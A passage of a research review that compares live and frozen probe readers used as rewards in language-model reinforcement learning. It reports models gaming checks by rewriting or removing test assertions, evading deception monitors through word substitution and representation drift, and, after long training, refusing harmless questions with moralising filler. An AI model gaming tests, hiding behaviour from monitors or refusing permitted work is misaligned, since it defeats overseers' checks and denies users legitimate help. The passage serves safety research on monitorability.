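The brain is imperfect evidence in any case. Byrnes says that human social instincts are less reliably kind than they seem in theory. His own interpretation is that many autistic adults find some innate social reactions overwhelming and learn habits that prevent these reactions, such as avoiding eye contact, while still understanding that someone is angry. If he is right, their belief about the other person's anger stays accurate, but the reward signal no longer responds to it.

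### The correction of 13 February

Byrnes soon added a correction. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the agent can already conceive of two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the probe. Prediction gives the agent no reason to invent the undetected plan or to prefer it. But if the agent happens to try it, the reward reinforces it, and the agent tries it more often. A plan that only partly escapes the probe can also earn a somewhat better reward, and training can then gradually improve on it.

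This is semantic evasion, which a frozen reader also allows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the undetected plan starts out 1/400 as likely as the honest plan, and each update multiplies this ratio by 1.1 because the undetected plan receives more reward. After 63 updates the two plans are equally likely. If the undetected plan instead starts with a probability of one in a million, a run that samples 160,000 answers has only about a 15% chance of producing it at all. The design is therefore safer when undetected plans are rare and no intermediate plans lead to them. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, because reward cannot directly reshape the learned structure of the beliefs.

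### World-model agents

Some existing agents divide the work in a similar way, though researchers built them to learn efficiently, not to protect a reading. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called Dreamer. Dreamer uses recorded experience to train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. It then trains a policy on sequences that the world model generates, keeping the world model's weights fixed while the policy learns. The policy also acts in the real environment to collect more experience.

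Dreamer trains its policy on sequences generated by a world model, with rewards from a predictor that reads the world model's internal state. As with a concept reader used as a reward, the policy is trained on a number read from a network's representations, and it can't raise that number by changing the predictor. However, the predictor estimates the environment's own reward, not a concept such as falsehood.

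The policy can still exploit the reader's mistakes. In the 2019 version, gradients run from the predicted values back through the world model to the actions, but they update only the policy. They push the policy toward actions the reader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) tested the second version on 55 Atari games, using the log-probability method described earlier instead. The policy learned from 468 billion generated states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs, and reached human-level scores. Heavy training against a learned reading can therefore improve real performance. But the Atari agent kept playing the real games, and their true scores corrected the reward predictor. A concept probe gets such corrections only if the developer collects new labels.

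Reward also affects the world model because most Dreamer versions train it to predict rewards, and the prediction error updates its representations. Only action learning is kept from updating the world model, and that separation varies across versions.

| Agent | What shapes the world model's representations | What policy learning updates | Who collects the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | predicting images and rewards | policy and value networks | the agent |
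| DreamerV2 (2020) | predicting images, rewards and episode endings | policy and value networks | the agent |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | the same, plus predicting values | policy and value networks | the agent |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | predicting video, then also recorded actions and rewards | policy and value heads, with the transformer frozen | a fixed dataset |

The entry for DreamerV3 matters most for a concept reward. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of stopping reward and value predictions from shaping the representations, which implies that both normally do. Since a value estimates future reward, a concept penalty in the reward would influence the representations through the value prediction. This influence would be milder than that of an attached score, because a prediction loss trains the model to forecast the penalty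 accurately, not to reduce it, but it could still move the activations that a fixed probe reads.

Blocking this path seems to reduce performance only slightly. Without reward gradients reaching its representations, DreamerV2's average score (relative to human records and capped at 1 per game) fell from 0.25 to 0.24. It did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18. Without gradients from image prediction, the score fell to 0.01. The agent's useful representations came almost entirely from predicting what it saw, as Byrnes's account of beliefs would suggest.

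Dreamer 4 is the version closest in form to a language model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a transformer to predict video, then train the whole network to also predict actions and rewards from a dataset. During reinforcement learning they freeze the transformer and update only small policy and value networks on top of it. A probe on that transformer would be a frozen reader that shares its representations with the policy. They report that training the whole transformer during this phase gives small benefits, but takes more compute and requires extra losses to preserve its other functions. Their agent collected diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the real game.

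### Gradient routing

A language model has no separate world model to hold fixed, but a developer can still choose which weights each update changes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masking the gradients during training, with masks that can depend on the data. In the simplest case, a mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it without changing the value the network computes. This lets the developer choose which part of the network learns from which examples.

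Byrnes's design would use a mask so that reward updates only the "desire" weights. A simple extension of the earlier two-number model shows the effect. In that model, u was the reader's score for a false claim, and u and c together set how often the policy wrote one. Because u had both roles, the rate of false claims settled at 12% under a detached live score. If a mask protects u, reward changes only c, and the rate falls towards zero, as it does with a frozen reader. Learning is slower, however, with 38% of claims false after two updates, compared with 27% under a frozen reader without a mask. Doubling the step size for c removes the difference.

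The most relevant experiments on language models use routing for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, which tries to gather cheating into weights that the developer can delete. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons, called the retain and forget adapters, to every layer of a frozen model. An imperfect monitor checks each answer for cheating. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers keep their reward but update only the forget adapter, with doubled gradients. After training, the researchers switch off the forget adapter.

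One small test shows that a model can learn to evade a monitor used as a reward. The model answered simple questions, and on questions about colour it earned a bonus for using any of four intensifying words, such as "actually". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When each detected word incurred a penalty, the model learned to answer that a banana is *indeed* yellow. GRAFT also applied the penalty, but only to a minority of answers, which the model wrote with the forget adapter off. The monitor did not affect the reward on the other answers, so the model gained nothing there by switching to "indeed".

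Another experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown arithmetic puzzles and let it rewrite the test that checked its answers. The monitor caught only the crudest kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the model stopped doing that but removed one of the test's checks in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT and the forget adapter off, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training, and its solve rate rose by about 16 percentage points in a version where cheating was impossible. With the same procedure but no routing, it cheated in roughly 22% of answers, so routing accounts for most of the improvement.

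In a further test, Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The monitor had labelled a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the fine-tuned model never did, whereas the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Each method was run only once, and developers don't always want a model to refuse an instruction to cheat.

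If the policy learns to cheat on every prompt, it produces no honest answers for GRAFT to reinforce. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail and used simple rule-based monitors, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty in practice.

Wong and colleagues tried a cruder method, which they call screening, to keep a monitor out of the reward. Flagged answers don't count towards the group average and produce no update. But Ward and colleagues found in their small tests that filtering out flagged answers leaves some cheating answers undetected. These answers still earn high rewards and update the whole model.

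### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines a protected representation with a concept reward. The Dreamer agents read a prediction of the environment's reward, and GRAFT's monitors inspect the text, not the activations, and mainly steer updates. Ward and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post that comes closer. It uses steering vectors (directions in activation space that push a model towards a behaviour) to set up two adapters for routing, but only to decide where learning goes, not as a reward. Fel and colleagues compared reward designs with detached, attached and separate frozen readers on their Countdown task, but tested none that shielded some of the policy's weights.

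An experiment to fill this gap would read a concept from the live policy, use a mask to apply the reward only to chosen weights, and let the other weights keep learning from prediction. It would also need a control with a detached live reader and no mask, to show whether the mask or the stop-gradient had preserved the reading. Comparison with a frozen reader would show whether the extra learning justified the added complexity.

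### Knowledge and preference in the same weights

The main obstacle for language models is finding weights that hold preferences but not knowledge. Byrnes says a major difference between brains and language models is that brains store beliefs and desires separately. In DreamerV2, the policy is a separate network with about 1 million parameters, and the world model has 20 million. A language model computes one probability for each possible next token. That probability starts as a prediction about text, and after reinforcement learning it is also a choice about what to say, so the same layers produce both the prediction and the choice.

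Experiments on editing facts suggest that a language model's knowledge isn't stored in one place. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* discusses a method that changes a single fact in a language model, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model then talks about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but doesn't mention it when asked about Rome. The essay still suggests that current systems contain a unified world model that nobody has noticed, or that more capable systems will form one. It proposes keeping only the world model, once researchers understand it, and training a new policy on top. This would resemble Dreamer 4's reinforcement learning phase, but nobody can yet extract a world model from a language model in this way.

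A developer could avoid the search by splitting the network at the probed layer. If reinforcement learning updates only later layers, it can't change the probe's reading of a given text. But if nothing else updates the earlier layers, they are a frozen reader without a second copy, and the policy might learn facts or skills in its later layers that the probe doesn't read. To improve on a frozen copy, the earlier layers must keep learning from prediction, and the later layers must adapt to those changes. GRAFT doesn't provide this split because its adapters sit in every layer, including those below any probe. However, switching both adapters off recovers the original model, which can serve as a frozen reader.

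The mask also has to cover the task reward, which passes through the same layers as the concept penalty. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the task reward alone was enough to make the original probe unreliable. Masking it is the design's main drawback, because a policy learning a difficult new skill may need representations that its starting weights lack. The small performance losses in the Dreamer experiments are encouraging, but they come from games in which the player can learn most of what it needs by predicting the screen. It is uncertain whether a language model could learn enough from predicting text to solve hard programming tasks.

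Researchers could try to build the separation during pretraining instead of looking for it afterwards. A proposal to do this with gradient routing, made in the discussion of Byrnes's argument, left open whether "desire" weights exist, whether a model built to have them would still be competitive, and whether training would find another way around the probe. GRAFT gives mixed evidence. Its forget adapter captured enough of the cheating that deleting the adapter worked. But Ward and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that this adapter absorbs related learning from unflagged answers, and they warn that useful skills can end up in it and be lost when it is deleted.

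### Indirect routes from reward to belief

Even a perfect mask blocks only the gradients that come from reward. The policy can still influence what the protected weights learn, because it often determines their training data. The first three Dreamer versions, for example, train the world model on experience that the policy collects. Suppose a developer penalized such an agent for entering situations that a probe classifies as dangerous. If the probe wrongly flagged a safe area, the agent would stay away and the world model would get little new data from it, so its representation of the area would stay poor and the false alarm could persist indefinitely. If the probe wrongly classified a dangerous area as safe, the agent would be drawn to it. The world model would then learn a great deal about the area, but a fixed probe would not be updated to correct the error.

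A language model faces a more direct version of this problem if the developer trains its "belief" weights on text the policy wrote. As noted at the start, probes for truth partly track agreement with most of the training text. Suppose 90 of 100 documents state a player's record correctly, and the other 10 share a false version that makes a biography more detailed. If the reader misses the falsehood, the false version earns more reward, and the policy writes it 200 times. If the developer then adds these biographies to the prediction data, 210 of 300 documents contain the falsehood. The protected weights may come to represent it as true, even though no reward gradient reached them.

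In this case the policy has changed the belief that the probe reads. Refitting the probe wouldn't help if the claim were labeled false but the network had come to represent it as true. The developer could prevent this by training the protected weights only on outside documents, as Dreamer 4 does with its fixed dataset. The reader would then learn nothing from the policy's own discoveries, such as a proof or an experimental result. To add these discoveries to the prediction data, the developer would first need to have them checked independently.

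## Experiments comparing live and frozen readers

Few researchers have trained the same model on the same task with both a live and a frozen reader. Fel and colleagues did so twice, once on a puzzle the model could cheat on and once on harmful requests. Wong and colleagues used only live readers, and *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used only a frozen one, but both teams tracked how well the probe kept working during training.

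Training can improve a model's behaviour while making the model less useful or harder to monitor, so the results below treat behaviour, usefulness and monitorability separately. Two tests measure monitorability. Applying the original probe to the trained policy shows whether a monitor built before training still works, and refitting a probe on the trained policy shows whether a new monitor could find the concept.

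### Cheating on Countdown

In the Countdown runs described earlier, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 150 updates, with three runs per design that differed only in random seed. The forbidden file held the target number, and the prompt gave an interval that contained it. A correct answer after n attempts received a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a policy that had the target number could get the full 1.0 on its first attempt.

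Without a penalty, the share of runs that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Penalising a random direction in activation space made no difference. Penalties based on an attached live score, a detached live score or the separate, larger frozen model each stopped the cheating within about ten updates, and the policies ended up solving 96–98% of puzzles without opening the file. On the training task, the choice among these three readers had almost no effect on behaviour.

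The 96–98% is weak evidence of skill because the target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a policy could earn full reward by learning that pattern. The chess puzzles, which none of the policies trained on, are a better test of whether a policy had learned not to open forbidden files. The starting model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and the policy trained without a penalty opened it in 99%, but none of the penalised policies opened it in more than 0.4%. The policy trained with the separate reader also solved more chess puzzles than the others, but that reader differed from the live ones in size as well as in being frozen.

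### Harmful answers and refusals

For harmful requests, Fel and colleagues rebuilt Libon and colleagues' experiment with the same data and the same penalty for departing from the original model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and an "abliterated" Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. Each run lasted 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts, with one seed per setting. There was no task reward, so the policy trained only on the harm score and the penalty.

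The attached design, which Libon and colleagues proposed, refitted a linear probe on layer 19 of the current policy after every update. The other two designs used a detached reward and replaced the fitted probe with the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers. One recomputed this direction on the live policy after every update, and the other read a frozen copy of the starting policy.

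An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers, with higher scores meaning more harm. For each design, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest harm on the JailbreakBench prompts among those that kept at least 95% of the starting model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions. The table gives results for the chosen checkpoints. The harm scores come from ClearHarm, a set of prompts not used to choose them. The forced-opening column shows the harm when the evaluators began the answer with compliant words.

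| Model and design | Harm | Harm with forced opening | Safe questions answered | Unseen safe questions answered | Ability relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 98% | 91% | 1.00 |
| Mistral, attached live probe | 0.21 | 0.22 | 98% | 91% | 0.97 |
| Mistral, detached live direction | 0.01 | 0.07 | 80% | 72% | 0.98 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 80% | 67% | 0.98 |
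| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 0.76 | 98% | 89% | 1.00 |
| Llama, attached live probe | 0.30 | 0.26 | 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Llama, detached live direction | 0.02 | 0.03 | 80% | 73% | 1.01 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 86% | 81% | 1.04 |

Both detached rewards removed nearly all harmful answers but made the models refuse more harmless questions. The Mistral policy trained with a frozen copy barely met the 80% minimum. It answered 67% of the safe questions not used for selection, down from 91% before training, while the policy trained with the attached probe still answered 91%. A developer who cares about refusals might reasonably prefer the attached design, even though it led to more harmful answers.

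The attached loss could push harm lower, to 0.05–0.07 on JailbreakBench by update 50 at the strength that Libon and colleagues used, but the policies then answered only 36–52% of safe questions. No attached setting got harm below 0.15 while meeting both conditions, whereas the frozen copy did so across a wide range of strengths. An attached probe that the researchers never refitted did worst, with harm stalling at 0.53–0.62. This agrees with the conclusion of Libon and colleagues that a probe that does not update is easy to exploit as an objective.

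The comparison somewhat favours the detached rewards because the researchers varied their strength, number of samples per prompt and discount, but varied only the strength of the attached loss. With one seed per setting, the best of many noisy runs tends to look better than the best of a few. The ClearHarm results reduce this concern, but not for refusals.

Training on text alone gave a different trade-off. The researchers used StrongREJECT to pick the most and least harmful of several answers, then used direct preference optimization to train the policy to prefer the least harmful one. Harm on ClearHarm fell only to 0.38 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama, but the policies still answered 90–91% of the unseen safe questions.

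### How much the frozen copy contributed

The detached live reader did nearly as well as the frozen copy on both models, so freezing explains little of the frozen copy's advantage over the attached probe. Much of the improvement came from the choice of direction. When Fel and colleagues kept the frozen copy but replaced the difference of averages with fitted probes, harm under a forced opening rose from 0.04 to 0.31–0.32 on Mistral and from 0.02 to 0.32–0.44 on Llama.

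Harm also depended on the discount γ, which set the penalty's horizon, or how far ahead each token's penalty extended (roughly 1/(1 − γ) tokens). Median harm on JailbreakBench was 0.02–0.07 with horizons of 1 to 10 tokens and 0.09–0.19 with a horizon of 100 tokens. Under a forced opening, harm with the 100-token horizon was 0.33–0.47. With a long horizon, the penalty for a harmful answer spreads over its whole opening, including words that the policy didn't choose.

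The results from the frozen copy are therefore specific to one training setup. Another team that read a fitted probe from a frozen copy and spread credit for the reward over a hundred tokens could get much worse behaviour, even with the same protection against drift.

### What the original probe still detects

To test monitorability on Countdown, Fel and colleagues passed a fixed set of transcripts from the untrained model through each trained policy. They needed fixed texts because a policy that has stopped cheating produces no examples of cheating to detect. The original probe's balanced accuracy was 0.98 before training. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 with an attached score, barely better than guessing, and 0.87–0.90 under the other designs. Probes refitted on the trained policies reached 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint, including under the attached score.

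For the policy trained with the separate reader, the reward didn't depend on the policy's own activations, but the original probe still lost around ten points, as it did with the detached live reader. Ordinary training can evidently cause this smaller loss, and the detached live score caused no additional drift detectable in this test.

The harmfulness runs showed a similar pattern with a different measure. The original probe's AUROC started at 0.87 and stayed there after training with no harm penalty. With an attached loss, it fell to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the program refitted the probe used for training. When the researchers used the same probe's score as a detached reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. After the attached runs, refitted probes reached 0.84–0.86.

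Another experiment changed only the gradient. The researchers started with a loss that read the frozen copy and affected the policy only through the policy's token probabilities, then added the original probe's attached loss. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. It is the study's cleanest evidence that the gradient through the reading harms the probe's performance, though it rests on one seed per model.

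These results also qualify the title of Libon and colleagues' paper, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. In this reproduction of their method, a developer could still read harmfulness after refitting the probe with fresh labels, but the original probe lost most of its accuracy, and the training loss did not show the drop.

Moving the monitor to a different layer would not have helped much. The attached loss read layer 19, but its gradient passes through all the earlier layers, so the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original layer-19 probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers. Small nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, about the same as in the control without a harm penalty, so there was no sign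 of the nonlinear encoding seen in the simulated network described earlier.

Attached training also made the loss misleading. The researchers excluded any token whose activation norm was more than twice the typical norm for the starting model. Over long runs, activations grew until tokens crossed this limit and dropped out of the training signal, so the loss could be low only because the policy had moved outside the range where the loss applied.

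How far a concept's direction turns during training is a poor guide to whether the original probe still works. The difference between average harmful and safe activations turned by up to 62° on Mistral under the attached loss, but it also turned by about 50° under the frozen copy's reward, where the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. Along a probe's direction w, the gap between the two averages is w·d, where d is their difference. Training can add a component to d that is perpendicular to both d and w without changing this gap, and a component 1.2 times as long as d turns the difference by about 50°. Developers should therefore test the old probe on labelled texts.

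### Long runs against a frozen copy

Fifty updates is a short run, so Fel and colleagues continued training against the frozen copy for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The results were excellent on both measures that a safety team might watch. Harm on JailbreakBench stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama.

The answers had become nearly useless. They had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralising monologues or repeated refusals. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, the Mistral policy wrote that it was not a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal activities. The Llama policy produced a string of half-finished disclaimers. The Mistral policy answered only 40% of safe questions, and the Llama policy 58%.

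This differs from semantic evasion because the frozen copy correctly judged these answers harmless. The reward had no term for usefulness, and the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak to make up for that over a long run. If refusals score below zero on the harm direction, each extra refusal may also earn a little more reward, which would explain why the answers grew longer.

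The two models also differed internally. The length of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the starting model's, and its original probes stayed within 0.03 of the control at every layer. Mistral's original probes lost more accuracy in its final layers. Llama also kept answering more safe questions after a much longer run. The architecture could explain these differences, but the Llama model also started with its refusals removed, and the penalty for departing from the original model had a weight of 4 on Llama and 16 on Mistral.

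The attached design also degraded the text, and by update 1,000 some of its answers were strings of fragments. Freezing the reader protected the monitor but did not protect against over-training on an incomplete reward.

### A live reader that missed half of the cheating

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ten seeds per design. Their main task was programming problems with a loophole that let an answer replace the function that tests it. A correct solution earned 3.0, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. An answer lost 3.0 if it was flagged by a probe on layer 22 of the current policy, which they had fitted on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The probe's score was detached, so no gradient passed through it.

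Most runs ended in cheating anyway. To see why, let R be the share of cheating answers that the probe flags, F the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake, and p the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. A successful cheat earns 3.5 − 3R on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3F. Cheating therefore pays better whenever

R − F < 1 − p.

The policy solved about 35% of problems when cheating broke out. For honest work to earn more than cheating, the share of cheats the probe caught (R) had to exceed the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged (F) by more than 0.65. On held-out answers from this task, it caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest answers, a difference of 0.41. Cheating would have earned an average reward of about 1.97 and honest work about 1.26, even before the policy adapted to the probe.

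The order of events fits this arithmetic. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy began with semantic evasion, cheating in ways that the probe also missed on the starting model's activations. Representation drift came later, once cheating had become the dominant behaviour. The drift lowered the probe's deception scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

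Wong and colleagues did not train with a frozen reader. A frozen copy with the same probe would probably also have missed much of the cheating, because the policy learned to cheat before its readings drifted. But a frozen reader would have prevented the drift from lowering R further.

A probe fitted on the task itself did much better. The researchers trained it on answers from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. On held-out data it caught 92% of cheats, and its reported accuracy and precision imply it wrongly flagged about 6% of other answers, so R − F was well above 0.65. Training against it suppressed cheating on the three seeds that had supplied its data and on seven new ones.

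The average drift in the readings was 0.0 on the repeated seeds (interval −0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 on the new seeds (interval −0.36 to −0.27), even though cheating didn't break out on the new seeds. A monitor's readings can therefore drift while the policy behaves well, and the cheating rate didn't differ between the two groups. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match the particular run very closely to prevent drift, which is impractical because it requires completing the bad run first.

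### Whether a reward penalty alone causes drift

In a 2026 study of deception probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that models shift their representations when the probe's score enters the loss. Wong and colleagues found drift from an ordinary reward penalty and present this as contrary to that study. No experiment has isolated the reason for the disagreement, but the setups differ in ways that could matter.

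The earlier setups used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to get the model to cheat, while Qwen3-4B found the loophole in ordinary training. A policy that already cheats at the start of training may need fewer changes to its layers than one that learns to cheat during the run. The size of the penalty could also matter. Across Wong and colleagues' designs, drift grew as the penalty made up a larger share of the reward, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.24).

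It is also hard to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the task reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the task reward alone shifted the original probe's readings. Wong and colleagues have some evidence that their penalty had an effect beyond that of the task reward. They had fitted probes at five layers but penalised only the reading at layer 22. The drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and the readings at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. General changes from learning the task would not obviously concentrate at the penalised layer. However, the same kind of penalty produced no drift on the repeated seeds, so a reward penalty can lead to drift but does not always do so.

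In one run, drift improved the monitor by reducing its false alarms. The researchers had set a low threshold for the deception probe, and at first it flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. Over 400 steps, the flags fell to nearly zero while the probe's readings drifted by −0.2. No cheating appeared during the run, so the amount of drift alone can't show whether a policy is evading a probe or just triggering fewer false alarms.

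The results also seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues, whose detached live readers left the original probe mostly intact. Part of the difference may come from the measurement since, as in the logic puzzles, scores can shift while the ranking that AUROC measures stays mostly intact. The pressure on the policies also differed. On Countdown, the penalty removed the cheating within ten updates, and its strength fell to zero in any group whose attempts all earned the same reward. In most runs with the deception probe, the policy kept cheating for hundreds of steps and was under pressure to lower the reading throughout. An accurate reader that quickly stops the behaviour may therefore lead to less drift than a weak one.

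### Lessons about the penalty

A penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward from the bad behaviour, but a very strong one can make the policy learn mainly about the probe. Wong and colleagues varied the monitor's share of the reward and found that larger shares led to fewer cheating runs (r = −0.65) but more drift. In the most extreme design, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. Under this design, 40% of runs collapsed: the policies stopped solving the problems and returned trivial or empty answers that the probe did not flag. The runs that collapsed against probes had an average drift of −0.62, the largest in the study.

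Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented drift entirely in the probe runs, but the policy still learned the cheats that the probe missed. Two teams found that discarding answers can fail even when the labels are good. Fel and colleagues removed attempts that opened the forbidden file on Countdown, and this worked in only one of three seeds. Wong and colleagues discarded answers using the true labels, yet cheating emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition of cheating left out answers that replaced the test but also solved the problem, so those answers kept their reward and replacing the test became more common.

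A monitor's accuracy before training predicted its performance poorly. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. Simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Real monitors make systematic errors, and during training the policy learns to give the answers they misjudge.

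In the biography task, a hallucination probe fitted on other data did not help. The researchers doubled the reward for detail, and without a monitor the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%. With the probe, the share was 10%, and it was 11% after they lowered the threshold, discarded flagged answers and replaced some of the hardest subjects with easier ones. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinating biographies in its calibration data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. A stronger language model that read only the text raised the share of supported claims to 32%. Prasad and colleagues had more success with factual claims. They fitted probes on their own model's graded claims and rewarded the model for correcting its claims.

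### A frozen copy that filters padded reasoning

Parekh and Goyal used a frozen copy to reduce needless reasoning. Reasoning models often continue after they could already give the right answer. To find that point, Parekh and Goyal interrupted the model after each step and told it to answer at once. They labelled every step after the first correct answer as padding and fitted a probe on the starting model's activations to predict the label. While the model trained, a frozen copy of the starting model processed its reasoning, and the probe scored each step from the copy's activations. If the average score exceeded a threshold, the answer lost its reward and had no effect on the update.

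Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the filter rejects two of the correct ones. Without the filter, the algorithm's normalisation gives each correct answer a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. With the filter, the rejected answers count as zeros in the group average, so the two remaining correct answers each get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Correct answers without padding therefore have more influence on the policy, and the rejected answers neither gain nor lose probability directly.

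The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths and programming and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use and general knowledge, with one run per condition. They report that padding fell by 11–100%, but most of these percentages are based on small counts. Flagged answers fell from 3 in 500 to none on maths (100%) and from 8 to 4 on general knowledge (50%). On tool use the confidence intervals overlap. The only large change was on programming, where flagged answers fell from 35 in 131 to 10.

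The filter's effect on programming ability is unclear. The final policy from the filtered run solved 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 for ordinary training, although the filtered run reached a higher peak during training (37% against 30%). In the ordinary run, the most padded third of answers was also the most accurate, with 33% correct compared with 9% in the least padded third. The filter therefore removed reward from the answers most likely to be correct, which may have slowed learning.

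The main measurement uses the same probe that trained the policy, so Parekh and Goyal added checks that don't rely on the probe. GPT-4.1, given a written description of padding, rated 73% of the filtered policy's programming answers as free of padding, up from 49%. But in side-by-side comparisons, a judge found the ordinary policy's programming answers more padded only 57% of the time, close to chance.

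They also tested whether training had made the probe less accurate. On the trained policy's programming answers, the original probe separated padded from unpadded reasoning with an AUROC of 1.00. The probe seems to have read the answers through the frozen copy, so this tests only whether the policy found text that fools the reader, and doesn't test whether the policy's own activations drifted. The perfect score is surprising, since the same probe had reached 0.93 on held-out data before training. A new probe fitted on the trained policy's activations classified 6.9% of programming answers as padded, close to the frozen probe's 7.6%.

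Parekh and Goyal's design and RLFR, by Prasad and colleagues, both use a frozen model for rewards. Parekh and Goyal nevertheless present this as a difference, saying that their design reads a frozen model instead of the changing policy.

### Which results have independent support

Every direct comparison between live and frozen readers comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial stake in the results. Its best-supported claim is that an attached score damages the original probe. The damage appeared in two settings, and Libon and colleagues had separately reported that policies exploit a fixed probe in this way. Goodfire also found that a detached live reader preserves the original probe nearly as well as a frozen copy, but no one has independently replicated this, and the evidence for harmful answers comes from single seeds.

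The main outside evidence on detached live readers comes from Wong and colleagues, and it is less favourable. Parekh and Goyal's runs support the frozen design but did not compare it with a live one.

The measures in the table differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a study. Where two values appear for one design, the first is for Mistral and the second is for Llama. A dash means there is no comparable number.

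| Design | Behaviour | Original probe afterwards | Refitted probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown, attached live score | cheating nearly gone, 96–98% solved honestly | balanced accuracy 0.57, from 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Same task, detached live score | the same | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Same task, separate frozen model | the same, with the best transfer to chess | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
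| Fel and colleagues, harmful answers, attached probe refitted after each update | harm 0.21 and 0.30, few extra refusals | AUROC 0.64 and 0.52, from 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Same task, detached live direction | harm 0.01 and 0.02, more refusals | 0.84 and 0.85 | – |
| Same task, frozen copy, 50 updates | harm 0.01 and 0.03, more refusals | 0.84 and 0.85 | – |
| Same task, frozen copy, 400 and 1,000 updates | very low harm, but only 40% and 58% of safe questions answered | 0.85 and 0.86 | – |
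| Wong and colleagues, detached live probe from other tasks | most runs cheat | average score shifts by −0.24 | – |
| Same task, detached probe fitted on the task, repeated seeds | no cheating outbreaks | no shift | – |
| Same task, detached probe fitted on the task, new seeds | cheating suppressed | average score shifts by −0.32 | – |
| Parekh and Goyal, programming, frozen copy | padded answers fall from 27% to 8% | AUROC 1.00, apparently on the frozen copy's activations | agrees with the original on how much padding remains |

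## Whether a frozen reader meets the objection to training on internals

Some AI safety researchers object to any training on readings of a model's internals, even when early results look good. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reason in a 2022 list of ways he expects advanced AI to go wrong, published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," arguing that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

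Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in 2025 and called the practice it bans "the Most Forbidden Technique". When a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T, the rule allows them to train on X but never on M or T, because T "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both writers and agrees with them about language models, but makes an exception for the brain-like designs described earlier.

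The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers need readings of a model's internals to find misbehaviour that its outputs don't reveal.
2. Training that rewards a low reading for misbehaviour rewards both stopping the misbehaviour and hiding it.
3. Training will find some of the ways to hide.
4. Whatever hides misbehaviour from the reading used in training also hides it from the reading used as a check.
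5. Therefore, training on the reading costs developers their check, and it does so exactly where misbehaviour remains.

Neither quoted passage distinguishes a live reader from a frozen one, and the second and fourth premises depend on that difference.

### Hiding in activations and hiding in text

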